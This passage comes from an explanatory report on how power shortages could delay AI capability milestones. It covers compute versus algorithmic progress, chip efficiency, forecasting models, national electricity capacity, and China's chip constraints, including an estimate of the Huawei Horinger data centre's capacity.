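Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the work towards them falls in the slow period. The delays are more useful than the dates, because the dates depend on a trend fitted in 2025. If extra computation brings diminishing returns, the delays get longer, and the milestone of one-week tasks comes seven years late instead of two.

To test the model, they compared large and small AI models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Algorithms hardly change within a family, so differences in horizon come mostly from computation. Across about four orders of magnitude of computation, the horizon rose roughly as the model predicts, but the curve flattened a little at the top. They don't consider this decisive, and the test covered only two families.

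The more serious doubt is about the second step, which treats computation as the only limit on research on algorithms. When they added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of computation cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But they explicitly rule out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems do the research and improve themselves rapidly on a fixed stock of chips. METR's paper on the metric, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), considered substantial automation of AI research likely once horizons reach tens of hours. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) described frontier models as increasingly doing this research.

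Even then, a lack of computing power might hold research back, because AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes an extreme case in which a company gets 1,000 times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, but no more chips. In the group's model, research speeds up only 25-fold.

### Can better algorithms make up the difference?

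Whitfill and colleagues estimate that, with fixed algorithms, ten times as much training computation makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. If a company has a third of the computation but its algorithms improve as fast as before, its horizon after four years is therefore about 60% of what it would have been. If algorithmic progress slows along with computation, the horizon is 36% of what it would have been.

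In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computation researchers had used to develop each of 36 improvements to training methods that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A team with only eight H100s could have developed half of them. Barnett concludes that limits on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, among the improvements that took a lot of computation, the amount required doubled every year.

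*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by contrast, presents evidence, partly extrapolated, that two changes could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, on which today's language models are based. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both bring larger efficiency gains in larger models, so developers would have gained much less from either if they had not kept scaling up.

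These results are compatible. Barnett counts improvements, and half of the improvements may bring much less than half of the gains. He also measures the computation needed to find an idea, while the other paper measures the computation needed to benefit from it. A small team might use little computation to discover a method that helps only in a training run it cannot power.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version, in which a new algorithm helps only if the developer has enough training computation to use it. Capability then has a ceiling proportional to the square of training computation, however good the algorithms become. With a third of the computation, the ceiling is about a tenth as high. The paper also offers a more hopeful reading of the same history, which is that developers may have found methods suited to large models because they were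 building ever larger ones. If power became scarce, they would have good reason to look for methods that work at a smaller scale.

### More efficient chips and fewer users

More efficient chips alone are unlikely to close the gap. To keep computation growing 2.8 times a year while power grows 1.5 times, efficiency would have to improve by 87% a year instead of 40%. In EPRI's scenario for a move to 8-bit training, efficiency improves by 52% a year. After four years at that rate, the company would have 44% of the computation it wanted, compared with 32% at the 40% rate.

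A company short of power could also take chips away from its customers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that uses 50% of its computation for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. If that company moved half of the customers' share to capability research, its computation for that research in the fourth year would be 46% of the planned amount instead of 32%. If research speed is proportional to the square root of computation, that research would run at 68% of full speed instead of 56%.

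To avoid losing any research computation, the company would have to take more capacity from customers every year. After about two years and five months, capability research would need all its chips, leaving none for customers or safety research. The company would be short of revenue long before then. Moving capacity to research is therefore a good way to get through a delay of several months, such as one caused by a late substation, but a poor way to handle years of slow growth.

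### How AI timelines treat power

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given capability seldom model electricity directly. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reviews several earlier models, including one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra with a median date of 2050 for transformative AI. These earlier models estimate how much training computation such a system would need, then forecast when someone will have that much. A power shortage changes the date only if the forecaster lowers the computation forecast to account for it.

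In defending *AI 2027*, its scenario of very rapid progress, AI Futures Project says it expects energy to be no big obstacle in 2027 or 2028, because companies need power only for the chips they can get, and the United States can probably find enough. But the group's computation forecast came to 435 GW of AI worldwide by 2030, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. That is more than 14 times Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025. Running constantly, that much AI would use electricity equal to about 12% of what the world generated in 2025.

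Europe 2031 forecasts slower growth in AI computing, but mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print advanced chips. In its forecast, annual growth falls from 2.2 times to 1.25 times by 2031.

Other forecasters worry more about money. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that current trends in computation and energy can continue to 2030, and lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons they might not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may cut investment sharply if it fails to generate revenue, which would leave progress more dependent on algorithms. A forum essay, *Slowdown After 2028*, estimates that without a transformative commercial success by about 2029, repeating this decade's growth in training computation would take until around 2050.

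Leaving power out of a forecast is reasonable for a milestone that is close, but less so for a distant one. In the worked example, a model that needs ten times today's computation arrives ten months late. One that needs 1,000 times today's computation arrives 2.6 years late, unless the shortage ends first. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2038 therefore has to consider new power plants, which matter little to a forecast for 2028.

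### What 30 GW means in different countries

A shortage in one country might just move the chips to another, but few countries could power many of them. Epoch AI compared 30 GW, the top of its 2025 forecast for American AI data centres in late 2027, with the average amount of power generated in each of five countries. The last column makes the same comparison for the 100 GW that Ostrovsky expects American AI to need in 2030.

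| Country | 30 GW as a share of average output | 100 GW |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2.5% | 8% |
| United States | 5–6% | 17–20% |
| Japan | 25% | 83% |
| France | 50% | 167% |
| United Kingdom | 90% | 300% |

As shares of installed capacity, which is higher than average output, the figures would be smaller.

Britain, France and Japan could still host individual campuses. New Carlisle's planned 2.2 GW would take about 7% of Britain's average electricity output, a lot for one customer but possible with enough new power plants. None of the three could take over a large part of the American build-out without a huge expansion of its grid. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Gulf states are also using their energy and capital to attract developers, so some of the chips could go there.

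### China has the power but not the chips

*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. China plans to add 1,500 GW of capacity between 2026 and 2030, more than the European Union's total installed capacity. Two-thirds of the new capacity is due to be renewable, so its average output will be much lower than 1,500 GW. OpenAI has warned the American government of an "electron gap", and Elon Musk has predicted that China will eventually "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, partly because of its electricity.

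So far China has made less use of this advantage than the totals suggest. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* estimates that Chinese data centres used about 140 TWh of electricity in 2024, while American ones used 184–231 TWh.

Export controls explain much of this. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, also find that Nvidia's total output is about 25 times Huawei's. High-bandwidth memory is the main shortage for now, but more of it would not close the gap. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

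Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows what this means for one site. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its computing capacity in four steps:

1. They used satellite images to find the buildings with enough cooling for AI chips. Four qualified, and three of these were running.
2. From the cooling equipment, they estimated that the four buildings could support 286 MW of IT power.
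3. They used Huawei's chip sales, with a four-month delay for installation, to work out which chips were inside. The three running buildings probably hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
4. Each 910C is worth about 0.76 of an H100, which gives a total of 81,000 H100-equivalents.

The 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI sites, and Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it.

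Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 MW of IT power for the three running buildings and 216 MW once the fourth opens. The 216 MW figure is lower than 286 MW because only about 76% of the racks in the area are reportedly in use. On these figures, the site gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, compared with roughly 1,200 at Colossus 2 in mid-2026, so it needs about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same computing.

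China could easily supply the extra power that its less efficient chips need. Matching Colossus 2 with Horinger's chips would take about 2.4 GW of IT power, or 3.3 GW with a generous allowance for cooling, which is 0.3% of the country's average output. The supply of chips is a tighter limit, because the match would take about 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs and Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026.

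Plans for newer sites fit this explanation. Epoch AI projects only 141,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger in early 2028. DeepSeek is building a data centre in Inner Mongolia that should eventually draw about a gigawatt. TechNode (2026) reports that the schedule for its first 160,000 Huawei chips depends on how fast Huawei can make them.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times Horinger's capacity. Because these chips are abroad, they don't run on China's cheap electricity.

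### A small lag despite a large gap

China's experience also roughly tests how much a shortage of computing capacity slows a country's AI progress. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution writes that the United States has roughly seven times as much computing capacity as China but leads by only six to nine months. If computing capacity grew 2.8-fold a year, a sevenfold gap would equal 23 months of growth.

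National totals only roughly indicate what one developer can use, but copying probably explains part of the difference. AI Futures Project argues that algorithmic secrets leak quickly between companies and countries. Anthropic also blames "distillation", the training of one model on another's answers, and loopholes in export controls. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stricter rules against its Chinese competitors, although leading Chinese developers themselves name computing power as a main constraint.

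An American power shortage might cause a longer delay than China's lag suggests. A developer that is behind can copy the leader, but if all the leading developers slow down together, they have nobody to copy.

Such a shortage would narrow China's gap with America only if China could get more chips. If American computing power grew 2.1-fold a year and China's grew 2.8-fold, the sevenfold gap would shrink to about 2.2-fold in four years. Such growth in China is unlikely before 2028 because Huawei's output is falling relative to Nvidia's. But AI Futures Project thinks China may make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement of the export controls stays weak. China's electricity supply would then become a much bigger advantage, especially if American companies were still waiting for power.
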